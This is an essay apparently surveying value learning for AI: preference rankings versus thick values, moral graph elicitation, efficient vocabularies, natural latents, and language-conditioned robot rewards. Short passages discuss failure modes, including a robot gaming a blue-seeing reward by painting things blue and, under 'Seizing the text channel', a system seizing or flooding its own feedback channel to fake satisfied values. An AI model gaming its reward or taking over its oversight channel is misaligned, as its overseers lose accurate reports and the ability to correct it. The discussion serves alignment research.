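One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A ranking of options omits those reasons. *The heterogeneity of human value types* gives the example of three vegans: one is concerned about health, one is concerned about ethics, and one is allergic to animal proteins. All three rank lentils above beef. If a shop starts selling beef grown from cells without killing an animal, the ethical vegan may buy it, but the allergic one still can't eat it. A model that had only their old rankings couldn't predict this difference.

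Reasons also determine which trades people will consider. Most people would accept a different flavour of jelly bean for a small discount, but a devout Muslim offered a discount to eat pork would probably take offence.

Another objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose Charlie has no preference between training with his friend and having dinner with his sister. If he valued them equally, free parking at the gym would make him prefer training. Often such a bonus does not create a preference, which suggests that he cannot rank the two evenings at all. Charlie does prefer the gym with free parking to the gym without it, so a machine using a level that merged the two evenings would wrongly conclude that he also prefers the gym with free parking to dinner. A level can therefore safely merge states only when the person values them equally, and a lack of preference does not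 establish that.

A defender of preferences can answer the objection about reasons by adding the reasons to the states. "Refuses beef on principle" and "refuses beef because of an allergy" then become different states, and a reward function can give them different values. This works in principle but requires an enormous number of states in practice, so the dispute is mostly about which description is manageable.

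Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. This would help when someone's preferences conflict or change, since a good assistant doesn't simply obey the latest one. But a good assistant also has to find out what the client wants, so it still needs a level at which to describe the client.

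In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept such as "loyal" thick because it describes as well as evaluates, unlike a thin concept such as "good", which only evaluates. A thick model would limit what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without deciding which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues want such models to distinguish values from passing fads and addictions, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply known values to new situations. For example, an assistant asked for health advice might establish that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

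Edelman and colleagues' main objection to preferences is that choices mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Economists and philosophers have tried to fix this by counting only the preferences people would have with full information, or those free from distorting conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and that nobody can decide this from preferences alone. They also observe that an interviewer could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether somebody values integrity, the interviewer has to know that questions about truth and kindness, or about promises under pressure, would reveal it. This is another problem for the proposal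 that a machine should simply ask.

Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with giving language models written principles and trusting them to interpret the words, because unstructured text doesn't separate values from slogans either. A machine that learned values from ordinary writing would face the same problem. But they say their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also addresses only part of what an assistant needs, because they want a thick model to separate values from other signals, including tastes. An assistant should know about tastes too, such as the woman's preference for one bakery's bread.

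### Asking 500 Americans

The most developed attempt to collect values in this richer form is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, which is a practical criterion, but expresses a value in wanting one quiet enough for an intimate talk.

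The method starts with a request that a user might send to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about whether to have an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what a good reply should pay attention to and writes the answer up as a "values card". Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a moral graph, where each link consists of a situation, a value, and a value that participants considered wiser.

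The cards describe people at a different level from political labels. "Pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" conflict, but a single reply can both encourage the girl to make her own decision and help her find people with more life experience to talk to, which are the criteria on two cards drawn from the interviews. The cards are therefore useful for writing the reply, but they do not settle whether abortion is right, and describing people at a level where they agree may leave out what they disagree about.

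Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. Among participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others did not judge their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody designated them as experts. The researchers did not train a model on the graph.

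This comes closest to directly testing endorsement, because participants saw a description of what they cared about and could accept or reject it. They also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterwards. The interview may have uncovered values they already had, or they may have adopted the language model's wording, as the coffee drinkers adopted a suggested description after thinking about details. High approval is compatible with both explanations. A better test would give some participants a well-written card based on somebody else's interview and see whether they endorsed it as readily.

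### Endorsement needs a level too

Anyone who endorses a description does so at some level of description. The smoker's request to have the cigarettes treated as an addiction, for example, uses the concepts "addiction" and "treat". A machine can learn from the request only if it already interprets the smoker as somebody who makes requests and means them. A machine that has no level of description therefore cannot use people's endorsements to choose one.

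Steiner concedes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that the approach is self-referential but finds this acceptable. Steiner holds that no true set of values exists independently of some way of modelling people, and that people may want a machine to reason about them in a particular way "with no deep justification needed". Lewis's definitions of belief and desire were also circular, and he could solve for both at once, as with simultaneous equations. Like such equations, Steiner's procedure can have more than one solution.

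Suppose a machine gives weight $w$ to what the smoker says and $1 - w$ to what the smoker does. The smoker tells the machine to go by what they say, but also throws away the nicotine patches and ignores every reminder, which the machine interprets as a wish for it to go by conduct. If $w$ starts at 0.6, the smoker's words outweigh the conduct, so the machine raises $w$ over repeated rounds until it relies only on what the smoker says. If $w$ starts at 0.4, the conduct outweighs the words, and the machine lowers $w$ until it relies only on what the smoker does. In both cases, the machine concludes that the smoker wants to be modelled the way it already models them.

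Somebody therefore has to choose the starting point, and the person being modelled cannot settle it by reflection. One clear advantage of starting with the level at which people already describe each other is that they can object to the descriptions. A smoker can object at once to "she wants cigarettes", but most people would not understand a description of themselves in terms of molecules well enough to object to it.

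## Whether language already describes people at that level

Ordinary language is a sensible place to start because people can object to a description written in it. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that the distinctions people draw in words are mostly the ones that matter to them. Most of the evidence for this premise concerns colours, chairs and cups, so its support depends largely on whether that evidence carries over to wants.

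### Chairs, furniture and kitchen chairs

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that the properties of real objects come in bundles, so the world is not a continuum that each culture cuts up as it likes. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on. People can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. Rosch and colleagues claimed that one level, which they called basic, matches these bundles best, and that "chair" belongs to it.

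They measured this with cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a particular attribute. To score a whole category, they added up the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Suppose a house contains 10 kitchen chairs, 10 armchairs, 20 tables and 10 houseplants. Every chair has a seat and a back, and the kitchen chairs and tables are bare wood.

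| Shared attribute | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept indoors | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Has a seat | not shared | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Has a back | not shared | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bare wood | not shared | not shared | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.53 |

"Furniture" scores badly because its members have little in common, and "kitchen chair" does too because armchairs share most of its attributes. In one experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of 90 kinds of object. Other experiments looked at the movements people make when using objects, at the objects' shapes, and at the names children learn first. All of them pointed to a basic level, though its position depended on who was tested. The students treated "tree" as basic, whereas ethnobiologists had found that languages first name plants at the level of oak and maple.

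Rosch later explained the basic level as a compromise between getting the most information and spending the least mental effort. The basic level gives a value learner a good first guess about substitutes. Someone who asks for a chair will usually accept a different chair but not a lamp. However, cue validity counts every attribute equally, whether or not anyone cares about it. A man with a bad back may care a lot whether he gets an armchair or a kitchen chair.

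### Simple and informative vocabularies

Rosch's compromise now has an exact form. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, consider a speaker who has a meaning $M$ in mind and says a word $W$, from which a listener tries to work out the state of the world $U$. An efficient vocabulary minimises

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the average number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. The second, $I(W;U)$, is its accuracy, the number of bits a word gives the listener about the world. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

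For example, suppose a man is equally likely to be furious, annoyed, grieving or lonely, and his friends need to know whether he wants company. There is a 90% chance he wants to be left alone when he is furious or annoyed, and a 90% chance he wants company when he is grieving or lonely. With $\beta = 3$, four possible vocabularies score as follows (lower is better).

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score |
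|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four moods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for furious or annoyed, one for grieving or lonely | 1 | 0.53 | -0.59 |
| One word for furious or grieving, one for annoyed or lonely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The best of these vocabularies separates anger from sadness. But if his friends instead needed to know how long his mood would last, and strong moods lasted longer, the best one would separate strong moods from mild ones, because a vocabulary is efficient only for a particular purpose.

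Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the formula on colour names. Speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies had named 330 coloured chips, and the researchers added data for American English. On average, the languages fell short of the theoretical optimum by 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 bits under an older measure of efficiency. The best-fitting values of $\beta$ were slightly above 1.

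To test whether any sensible set of colour names would do as well, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its colour categories along the range of hues. Of the real languages, 93% did better than all their altered versions, and the rest did better than most of theirs. The theory's main failure was predicting a word for yellow in languages with very few colour words. The languages with the simplest systems do not have one.

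Artificial neural networks can also develop this kind of efficiency, so it does not require a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a game in which they had to tell colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human vocabularies do, but this depended on their having to communicate in discrete symbols.

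### Whether mental words are efficient too

Researchers have extended the approach beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied it to names for containers and animals. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* lists successes with kinship terms, number words, quantifiers and several other kinds of word, but none with words for wanting or believing.

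The closest result concerns verbs such as "know" that can go with both statements and questions. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes a proposed rule that no language has a verb of this kind that implies truth in only one of the two uses. "Know" implies truth in both. If Ann knows that the shop is shut, then it is shut, and if she knows who shut it, she has the right person. "Be certain" implies truth in neither. Steinert-Threlkeld invented two verbs that break the rule. "Knopinion" means "know" before a question but "have an opinion" before a statement, and "wondows" means "know" before a statement but "be uncertain" before a question. Neural networks learned "know" and "be certain" more accurately than either invented verb.

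This suggests that languages have verbs like "know" partly because the logic of these verbs is easy to learn. It does not show that a listener learns anything useful when people's states are sorted into knowledge, belief and desire. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also caution that most explanations of this kind show only how a pattern could have arisen.

Emotion words provide some evidence. In *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999) searched dictionaries of other languages for equivalents of 25 groups of English emotion synonyms. Assuming that languages had named the most widespread categories first, they inferred that anger and guilt came first, followed by categories such as alarm and depression, with eagerness among the later ones. The similar order across languages suggests that speakers everywhere have had similar things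 to say about one another, although dictionaries record only that a word exists, not how much a listener learns from it.

A proper test would copy the one for colour. Researchers could record what people did next, measure how much listeners learned about it from words such as "wants" and "hopes", and compare these words with altered vocabularies that grouped mental states differently. Until somebody does this, the claim that mental words are efficient rests on analogy with other parts of the vocabulary. The analogy is somewhat plausible, because people talk about each other constantly and a useless vocabulary would probably not have survived. But there is no space for measuring distances between mental states that is as good as the agreed one for colours.

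### Concepts that different learners share

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a more ambitious reason to expect language to describe people at that level. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners settle on the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. A machine would then form the concept "tree" because there are trees, even if it had never read about them. If "what this person wants" is a concept of the same kind, a machine might learn it without imitating human psychology.

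Wentworth and David Lorell made this precise with "natural latents". A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the evidence. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for a learner who knows $\Lambda$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: a learner can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

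Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two runs of 1,000 flips. Someone who knows the 70% learns nothing about the second run from the first. Either run also reveals the figure to within about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error). The coin's bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. The result of the first flip is not a natural latent, because the second run does not reveal it. Neither is "whether the coin favours heads", because someone who knows only this can still learn more about the second run from the first.

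Two learners who explain the same evidence with natural latents must have equivalent ones. Suppose Alice's latent exactly meets the mediation condition and Bob's exactly meets the redundancy condition. Bob can calculate his latent from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and get the same answer. Given Alice's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so anything calculated from one is independent of anything calculated from the other. Bob's latent is therefore independent of itself given Alice's, which is possible only if it has a single fixed value for each value of Alice's. So Alice's latent determines Bob's. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other.

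Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show that the result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately. They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee that one learner could translate another's concepts.

Wentworth had already applied the hypothesis to human values in *Alignment by Default* (2020), arguing that they could be a natural concept despite being a messy product of evolution, because trees are too. "Tree" is a natural concept because it summarises the information one tree gives about others elsewhere. A system trained to predict large amounts of data might therefore form a concept of human values, and a little further training with human feedback might attach its goals to that concept. Wentworth put the chance of this working at about 10%. The main danger, which Steiner had also seen in learning from labelled examples,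 was that "what the humans rate highly" would fit the feedback better than "what the humans value".

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, argued that the theorems available then did not establish the natural abstraction hypothesis and that it had little experimental support. The 2025 results answer part of the first complaint, but they show only what follows if a natural latent exists, not that one exists for a given subject. Steiner objected to using the theory for values because there are too many natural concepts. What a woman chooses, what she says she wants, what pleases her and what she would approve of on reflection could all be natural, and a value learner has to pick one.

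The person who takes cake on seven evenings out of ten is like the coin. Their evenings have a natural latent, the 70% rate, but observers can't tell from it whether the person prefers cake or keeps giving in to it. Adding the person's remarks and shopping to the evidence would give the observers more variables in common, but the theorem would not determine which one to call the preference. So natural latents may explain why a machine and a person would both have the concept "cake", but they give much less reason to expect the two to agree about "wants".

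Results from experiments on trained models are also mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews evidence that larger vision and language models increasingly agree about which things are similar, as the hypothesis predicts. It also reports that language models reproduce the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep, which could include distinctions that somebody cares about.

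### Why talking may be necessary

The argument in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) is more about communication than concepts. It begins with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may do something the principal would not have wanted. For example, a homeowner wants the best price for a house, while the estate agent wants a quick sale.

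LaCroix argues that delegation fails more because one party knows things the other doesn't than because the two want different things. If the homeowner knew everything the estate agent knew and did, a contract could reward exactly the right actions, even though the agent still preferred a quick sale. Delegation can also fail between parties who want exactly the same thing. Suppose one player thinks of a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. The guesser will usually fail unless the first player can tell them the number.

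On this view, aligning a machine with a person is mainly a problem of passing on information, and more complicated values require a richer means of communication. Language is uniquely rich because speakers can combine words into new sentences and so be as specific as they like. Asking people what they prefer is also much faster than working it out by watching them. LaCroix concludes that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication.

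A necessary condition is one that alignment cannot do without, whereas a sufficient condition would guarantee it. LaCroix calls it obvious that language is not sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to align their values. For example, an estate agent can understand every word the homeowner says and still sell the house for too little. The point about contracts also assumes that somebody can enforce them, which may not be possible with a very capable machine.

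Language may not even be necessary for alignment. In an earlier draft, LaCroix set out the argument for necessity, which starts from the premise that language is the richest known way to transfer information and concludes that sufficiently complex values require it. The conclusion follows only if complex values need everything that language offers. LaCroix accepts that the arguments at least make plausible the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment, which is enough for Steiner's proposal.

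LaCroix's argument does not directly support premise 5, because people can use language to describe things at any level. A chemist and a novelist can both describe a strawberry in English. LaCroix gives a reason to let people tell machines what they want, but does not specify which words they should use.

LaCroix is also pessimistic about language models, arguing that they learn the form of language without its meaning. But LaCroix grants that a merely functional understanding might be enough to correct some misalignment. The mechanism Sahin and colleagues found, which helps a model predict where Alice will look for the food truck, is some evidence of functional understanding.

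### Telling a robot what to look at

Roboticists have tested whether language can pick out the features that matter to a task. A robot that learns from demonstrations also observes many details that don't matter. Suppose a person shows it five times where to put a cup, and the scene contains 32 irrelevant yes-or-no details, each equally likely to be yes or no in any demonstration. The chance that a given detail is the same in all five is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16, so on average two irrelevant details will look like part of the task. If a language model first narrows the 32 details to four plausible ones, that average falls to 0.25.

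Andi Peng and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*. A user describes the task, a language model selects the relevant features of the scene, and the robot learns from a few demonstrations in which only those features are visible. In simulated tasks, the model's selections resembled those that people designed by hand and took much less time to produce. The robots also performed better when the demonstrations contained misleading coincidences. The researchers also demonstrated the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm.

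The weakness is that the language model may leave out something the person cares about, which no number of demonstrations can restore. If someone keeps cups away from a laptop and the laptop is missing from the robot's input, every placement will look arbitrary. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng and others, 2024) uses changes in people's behaviour as a clue. When a person acts differently in two scenes that should call for the same action, the language model generates preferences that could explain the difference, and the system queries the person if the model is uncertain. ALGAE, another 2024 system, uses a language model to generate features, then estimates from the demonstrations how much each one matters. If the features cannot explain what the person did, it generates more and estimates again.

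In *Masked IRL* (Hwang et al., 2025), a language model marks which parts of the scene an instruction makes irrelevant, and training then discourages the learned reward from changing when those parts change. If an instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to interpret it. In simulation and on a real robot, the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine instructions with demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

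These are the most direct tests of premise 5, because the robots had to satisfy preferences, not just classify things. They show that language is a good source of guesses about what matters, and that behaviour can reveal when a guess has left something out. But they cover a small part of life. The features were mostly objects and positions with ordinary names, and the robots did not have to distinguish wishes from temptations.

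### More than one efficient psychology

Steiner argues from changes in people's psychological theories that efficiency does not single out one set of concepts, and the research on colour supports this. The formula has a different optimum for each value of $\beta$, so a language can be efficient with few colour words or with many. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a study of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, at two points 40 years apart. In that time its speakers added colour terms and drew finer distinctions, and the vocabulary was close to optimal at both points.

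The optimum also depends on how often people need to say each thing. Hupka and colleagues report that Cree has about 30 verbs for being angry from different causes, including one for being angry from walking. Most efficiency studies assume that every language has the same needs. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) dropped this assumption for words for relatives in four languages and examined how differing needs affect the trade-off. Needs plausibly also differ for mental words. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Americans used mental-state words in 97% of their labels for facial expressions and Hadza participants in 70%. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* found a stark difference of the same kind between Polish speakers and speakers of Maniq.

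A category is convex if anything that lies between two of its members also belongs to it, as a shade between two reds is red. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) proved that a vocabulary can be efficient or convex without being both, although the most efficient colour vocabularies are mostly convex.

A defender of the proposal can accept all this and reply that if many psychologies are efficient, that is a reason to copy the one a person actually uses, as Steiner proposed. The argument from efficiency then supports only the claim that this psychology is probably reasonable. It cannot settle which language, or which century's version of a language, the machine should learn from.

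### Words that excuse and commit

Efficiency studies treat words as a way to inform a listener. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people also use mental words to regulate each other. A man who says "I want to be a better father" is partly asking others to hold him to it. If he then misses his son's birthday, they will complain that he let them down, not that they predicted wrongly. Tadeusz Zawidzki similarly argues in *Mindshaping* (2013) that people can predict each other largely because teaching, imitation and social norms have made them behave in predictable ways. The emotion words fit this picture. Anger and guilt, the two categories that Hupka and colleagues place first, are both useful for getting people to change their behaviour, and Hupka and colleagues suggest social control as one possible motive for naming emotions.

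A well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe (2003), reported in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, shows how much these other uses can affect what people say about minds. Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring either way. Of those people, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In a second version, the programme helped the environment and the chairman cared just as little, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

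The chairman wants profit in both stories. A machine that took "intentionally" as a plain report of his aims would wrongly infer that he wanted to harm the environment. Similarly, "she didn't mean it" is much stronger evidence of what she wanted when it comes from a witness who saw the accident than when it comes from a friend who wants everybody to make up.

This makes text harder to interpret, but in some ways it makes mental words more useful to a value learner. From the father's commitment, the learner can infer not only what he will probably do, as it could from a prediction, but also which of his future choices he would count as failures. It could not get that normative assumption from observation alone. If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, people also try to live up to what they say about themselves, which makes the statements more accurate over time. The learner has to work out what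 a speaker is doing with a sentence before deciding what the sentence reveals. People learn to do this, and they leave a great deal of evidence about it in arguments, apologies and court reports.

### What goes without saying

People mostly write about what is worth mentioning. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013) pointed out that a very large collection of web text mentions people murdering far more often than people blinking. A learner that assumed events happen as often in life as they appear in text would misjudge how people spend their days.

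The same distortion affects what a learner would infer about wants. Suppose dieters give in to temptation on 10% of evenings. They write about 5% of those evenings, but only about 0.1% of the evenings when nothing happened. The share of written-up evenings on which somebody gave in is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.001} \approx 85\%$$

A machine that believed this would treat every dieter as almost helpless, and might lock the kitchen.

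Language models partly correct for reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models of the time estimated the frequency of common but unmentioned things better than simple counts did. But the models overestimated how often very rare events happen, which made that part of the distortion worse. Paik and colleagues (2021) found that training on images as well as text reduced the effect of reporting bias on what models learned about the colours of objects.

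Reporting bias is a limited problem for premise 5. It distorts a learner's estimate of how often people want things, but the learner can correct that by observing people. It distorts the concepts less, because a dieter who writes only about bad evenings still describes them in terms of wanting, resisting and regretting. A learner may miss concepts that nobody has reason to mention. Hardly anyone writes that they want their dinner not to be poisoned, so a learner has to infer the wish from how people react when something goes wrong.

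### Words for situations nobody has met

Some words have no settled use outside familiar cases. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture", and asked what we would say about a cat that grew to a gigantic size. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it would still be one. The use of "flourishing" is even less settled, because people already disagree about which ordinary lives it describes. If a new drug let somebody enjoy the same simple task for 50 years without boredom, one English speaker might call that a flourishing life and another a wasted one, and neither would be misusing the word.

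More text cannot resolve this, because the writers had no reason to decide the question. A more precise vocabulary would not help either, since the same two people would still disagree if they had a full description of the drug's effect on the brain. People have not decided what they value in such a case, and language only reveals that they haven't. The best a machine could do is recognise that the word's meaning does not settle the question, explain what the drug would do, and leave the decision to the people concerned. It can learn to recognise such cases from language, since people often write "it depends what you mean by" just before a disagreement of this kind.

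### How little the proposal needs from language

The arguments from efficiency and from natural latents are both meant to show that the words people have are good ones. The proposal needs only a weaker claim, because speakers are not limited to single words. If "chair" is too broad, a man can ask for "a chair with arms". If he cannot describe what he likes about a chair, he can point and say "one like that". The woman who always buys from one bakery can name it even if she cannot describe the bread. Ordinary language therefore offers many levels of description, and a speaker can move to a finer one whenever the current one leaves out something important.

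The description does not have to be perfect either. Suppose it merges only outcomes whose worth to the person differs by at most $\varepsilon$, and a machine values each description at the midpoint of its range. Each estimate is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the person can lose at most $\varepsilon$ when the machine chooses between two descriptions. For Charlie, "training at the gym" covers outcomes worth 6 and 10, so $\varepsilon$ is 4. The machine would value training at 8 and choose it over a film worth 7. If his friend turned out to be ill, training would be worth 6, and Charlie would lose 1 by missing the film.

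The proposal therefore needs to assume only that people can usually tell if a description leaves out something they care about, and can add it, when they hear the options in ordinary words and know the relevant facts. This has to hold only for the choices that a machine will actually make. It does not require words to match the structure of the world, every culture to share one psychology, or the machine's first description to be right.

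The assumption is plausible for gyms and chairs, and the robot experiments support it for objects on a table. It is false for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as infants and some patients with dementia. It also requires people to know the relevant facts. Oedipus knew the word "mother" and would have used it, but he did not know that it applied to Jocasta, so a machine that knew would have had to tell him.

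## From words to actions in the world

A machine that knows who Jocasta is can help Oedipus only if its word "mother" refers to the right relationship in the world and his wish not to marry his mother affects what the machine does. Premise 6 is that engineers can meet both conditions without the words losing their meaning. Steiner sketched such a system in 2019 and then looked for ways it would fail.

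### One internal state for words and sights

Steiner started from a simple device, a camera connected to a captioning program and a learning system that gets a reward when the caption matches a goal. If the goal is "cat", the camera will look for cats, but getting it to look for what is best in life is a lot harder.

Even for simple goals, a reward based on a robot's camera image easily goes wrong. Alignment researcher Alex Turner gave the example of a robot that is supposed to gather all the blue blocks in a room and gets a reward for seeing blue. This may work while the robot can only carry blocks, but once it has a brush and blue paint, it can earn the same reward by painting things blue.

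Steiner therefore wanted the goal to apply to the system's model of the world. Let $O_t$ be what the system observes at time $t$, $S_t$ its internal state (what it currently takes the world to be like), and $T$ a piece of text. The system learns four mappings:

- $(O_t, S_t) \to S_{t+1}$ updates the internal state after an observation.
- $(O_t, S_t) \to O_{t+1}$ predicts the next observation.
- $T \to S$ turns a description into an internal state.
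- $S \to T$ turns an internal state into a description.

Chaining the first mapping with the last gives $(O_t, S_t) \to T_{t+1}$, which produces a description of the world as the system now represents it. Much of the training needs no captions, since the system can learn to predict recordings and reconstruct sentences separately. It also learns to translate between recordings and sentences, using captioned scenes. Because all these tasks use the same internal state, Steiner expected the system to need fewer captioned scenes.

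In this design, words and observations should share associations but not the rules for what comes next, because a novel can skip ten years between two sentences, while water in a kettle has to pass through every temperature on its way to boiling.

To set a goal, the designer writes a phrase such as "human values satisfied". The text mapping turns it into a direction in the space of internal states, and the system chooses actions it expects to move the world in that direction. Steiner thought "you did what we wanted" would be a bad phrase, because the system could make it true by changing what people want. "Human values as of 2020" avoids this problem, and the designer could add friendship, learning, enjoyment and interesting lives.

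A small error in the direction does more harm the further the system moves the world, so the hope that the system will have absorbed enough common sense to make such errors harmless may hold only for small changes. The same error can be harmless in a system that tidies a kitchen but disastrous in one that reorganises an economy. Suppose the direction is wrong by 10 degrees. Each unit of movement then brings 0.98 units of what people wanted and 0.17 units of something else. People may not notice the 0.17 after one unit, but after 100 units the unintended change has grown to 17 units.

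According to a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, the scheme's main attraction is that the system would get better at understanding what people want as it became more capable. The summary also lists two weaknesses: the scheme has no protection against Goodhart's law, and it does not obviously address metaethics, the question of what makes anything good.

### Fur without dogs

Steiner used language because of the problem of alien concepts. An image classifier might learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur. It would do well on ordinary photographs, but would miss a hairless dog and might mistake a fur coat for a dog. Similarly, a system that learned "human values" from examples could rely on superficial features, such as smiling faces, that happened to fit all the examples.

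The remedy was to push the system to form a concept for each word. "Dog" appears in sentences about barking, vets, leads, puppies and dogs that have lost their fur, and a concept that has to make sense of all these sentences can't be a texture. This should work well for "dog", because people use the word for many purposes and can usually check whether it applies. "Human values" appears mostly in essays and mission statements, so a concept that made sense of those sentences might capture how people write about values but little of what they value.

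In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT found a way to make alien concepts visible. They adjusted the pixels of a source image until a classifier represented it internally in the same way as a quite different target image. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked to people like the source, even though the classifier treated it as nearly the same as the target. The adjusted image looked like the target when they used a classifier trained to ignore changes too small for people to notice.

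Training can therefore make a system's concepts more like people's, at least for images. But the experiment also shows why a concept can pass every ordinary test and still be unsafe as a goal. The researchers found the adjusted image by searching for it, and no photographer would have produced it by accident. A system that plans also searches, so it could find similar failures that ordinary tests miss.

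### Seizing the text channel

One reader of Steiner's post thought the scheme would lead to wireheading, a familiar failure in alignment research. On this reading, the system tries to receive the text "you did what we wanted", and the surest way to do that is to take control of whatever supplies the text. Changing the phrase would not help, since every phrase arrives through the same channel.

Steiner agreed that this was a serious problem and traced it to the described scenes. Somebody types the descriptions, so the system can predict them most accurately by modeling the keyboard. But the rest of the training rewards the system only for finding patterns that language and the world share. The system might fill its own text channel with reports that human values were highly satisfied, but people do not use those words to describe a machine reading its own messages. A more fitting description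 would be that a swarm of nanomachines was protecting a text channel, and that sentence does not point in the direction of the goal.

Steiner then had doubts about this answer, because with unlimited data and computing power, training on shared patterns would also reveal how text physically gets into the machine. Steiner expected the system to also keep the ordinary relation between descriptions and things, but was not sure whether that would be enough. Leaving out the described scenes would create a different problem, because the patterns in language might match the patterns in the world in more than one way, and the scenes help to pick the right match.

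The critic had in mind a system whose planner scores the text it expects to receive, which gives the system a reason to take control of the channel. Steiner's system scores the state it expects the world to be in, so a false message adds nothing to the score if the system's concepts are sound and stay fixed. However, a system that keeps learning from described scenes while it acts could fill the channel with favorable reports, train on them, and come to associate "human values satisfied" with whatever it happened to be doing. Fixing the concepts before the system acts would prevent this, but would also stop anyone from correcting them later.

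### A robot that kneels on request

In 2023 engineers built a simple relative of the scheme. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. The reward for a simulated robot was the similarity between a picture of it and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

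$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot i(s)}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert i(s) \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the list for the sentence and $i(s)$ is the list for a picture of the robot in state $s$. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A standard learning algorithm then found movements that raised this value, without anyone writing a definition of kneeling.

The robot learned five of the eight poses that the researchers tried. It knelt, stood up, raised its arms, did the splits and sat in the lotus position in 100% of the trials they checked. It put its hands on its hips in 64%, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. A trial counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time. Standing on one leg may have been impossible because the robot has round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the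 researchers suspect that CLIP could not tell them apart. One of the researchers judged all the trials, so the percentages are approximate.

The results depended heavily on how the robot looked. With the simulator's original colours, it learned to kneel in 36% of trials. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. A person would recognise kneeling in either colour scheme. CLIP's concept of kneeling evidently depended on images looking like photographs, much as the classifier's concept of a dog depended on fur.

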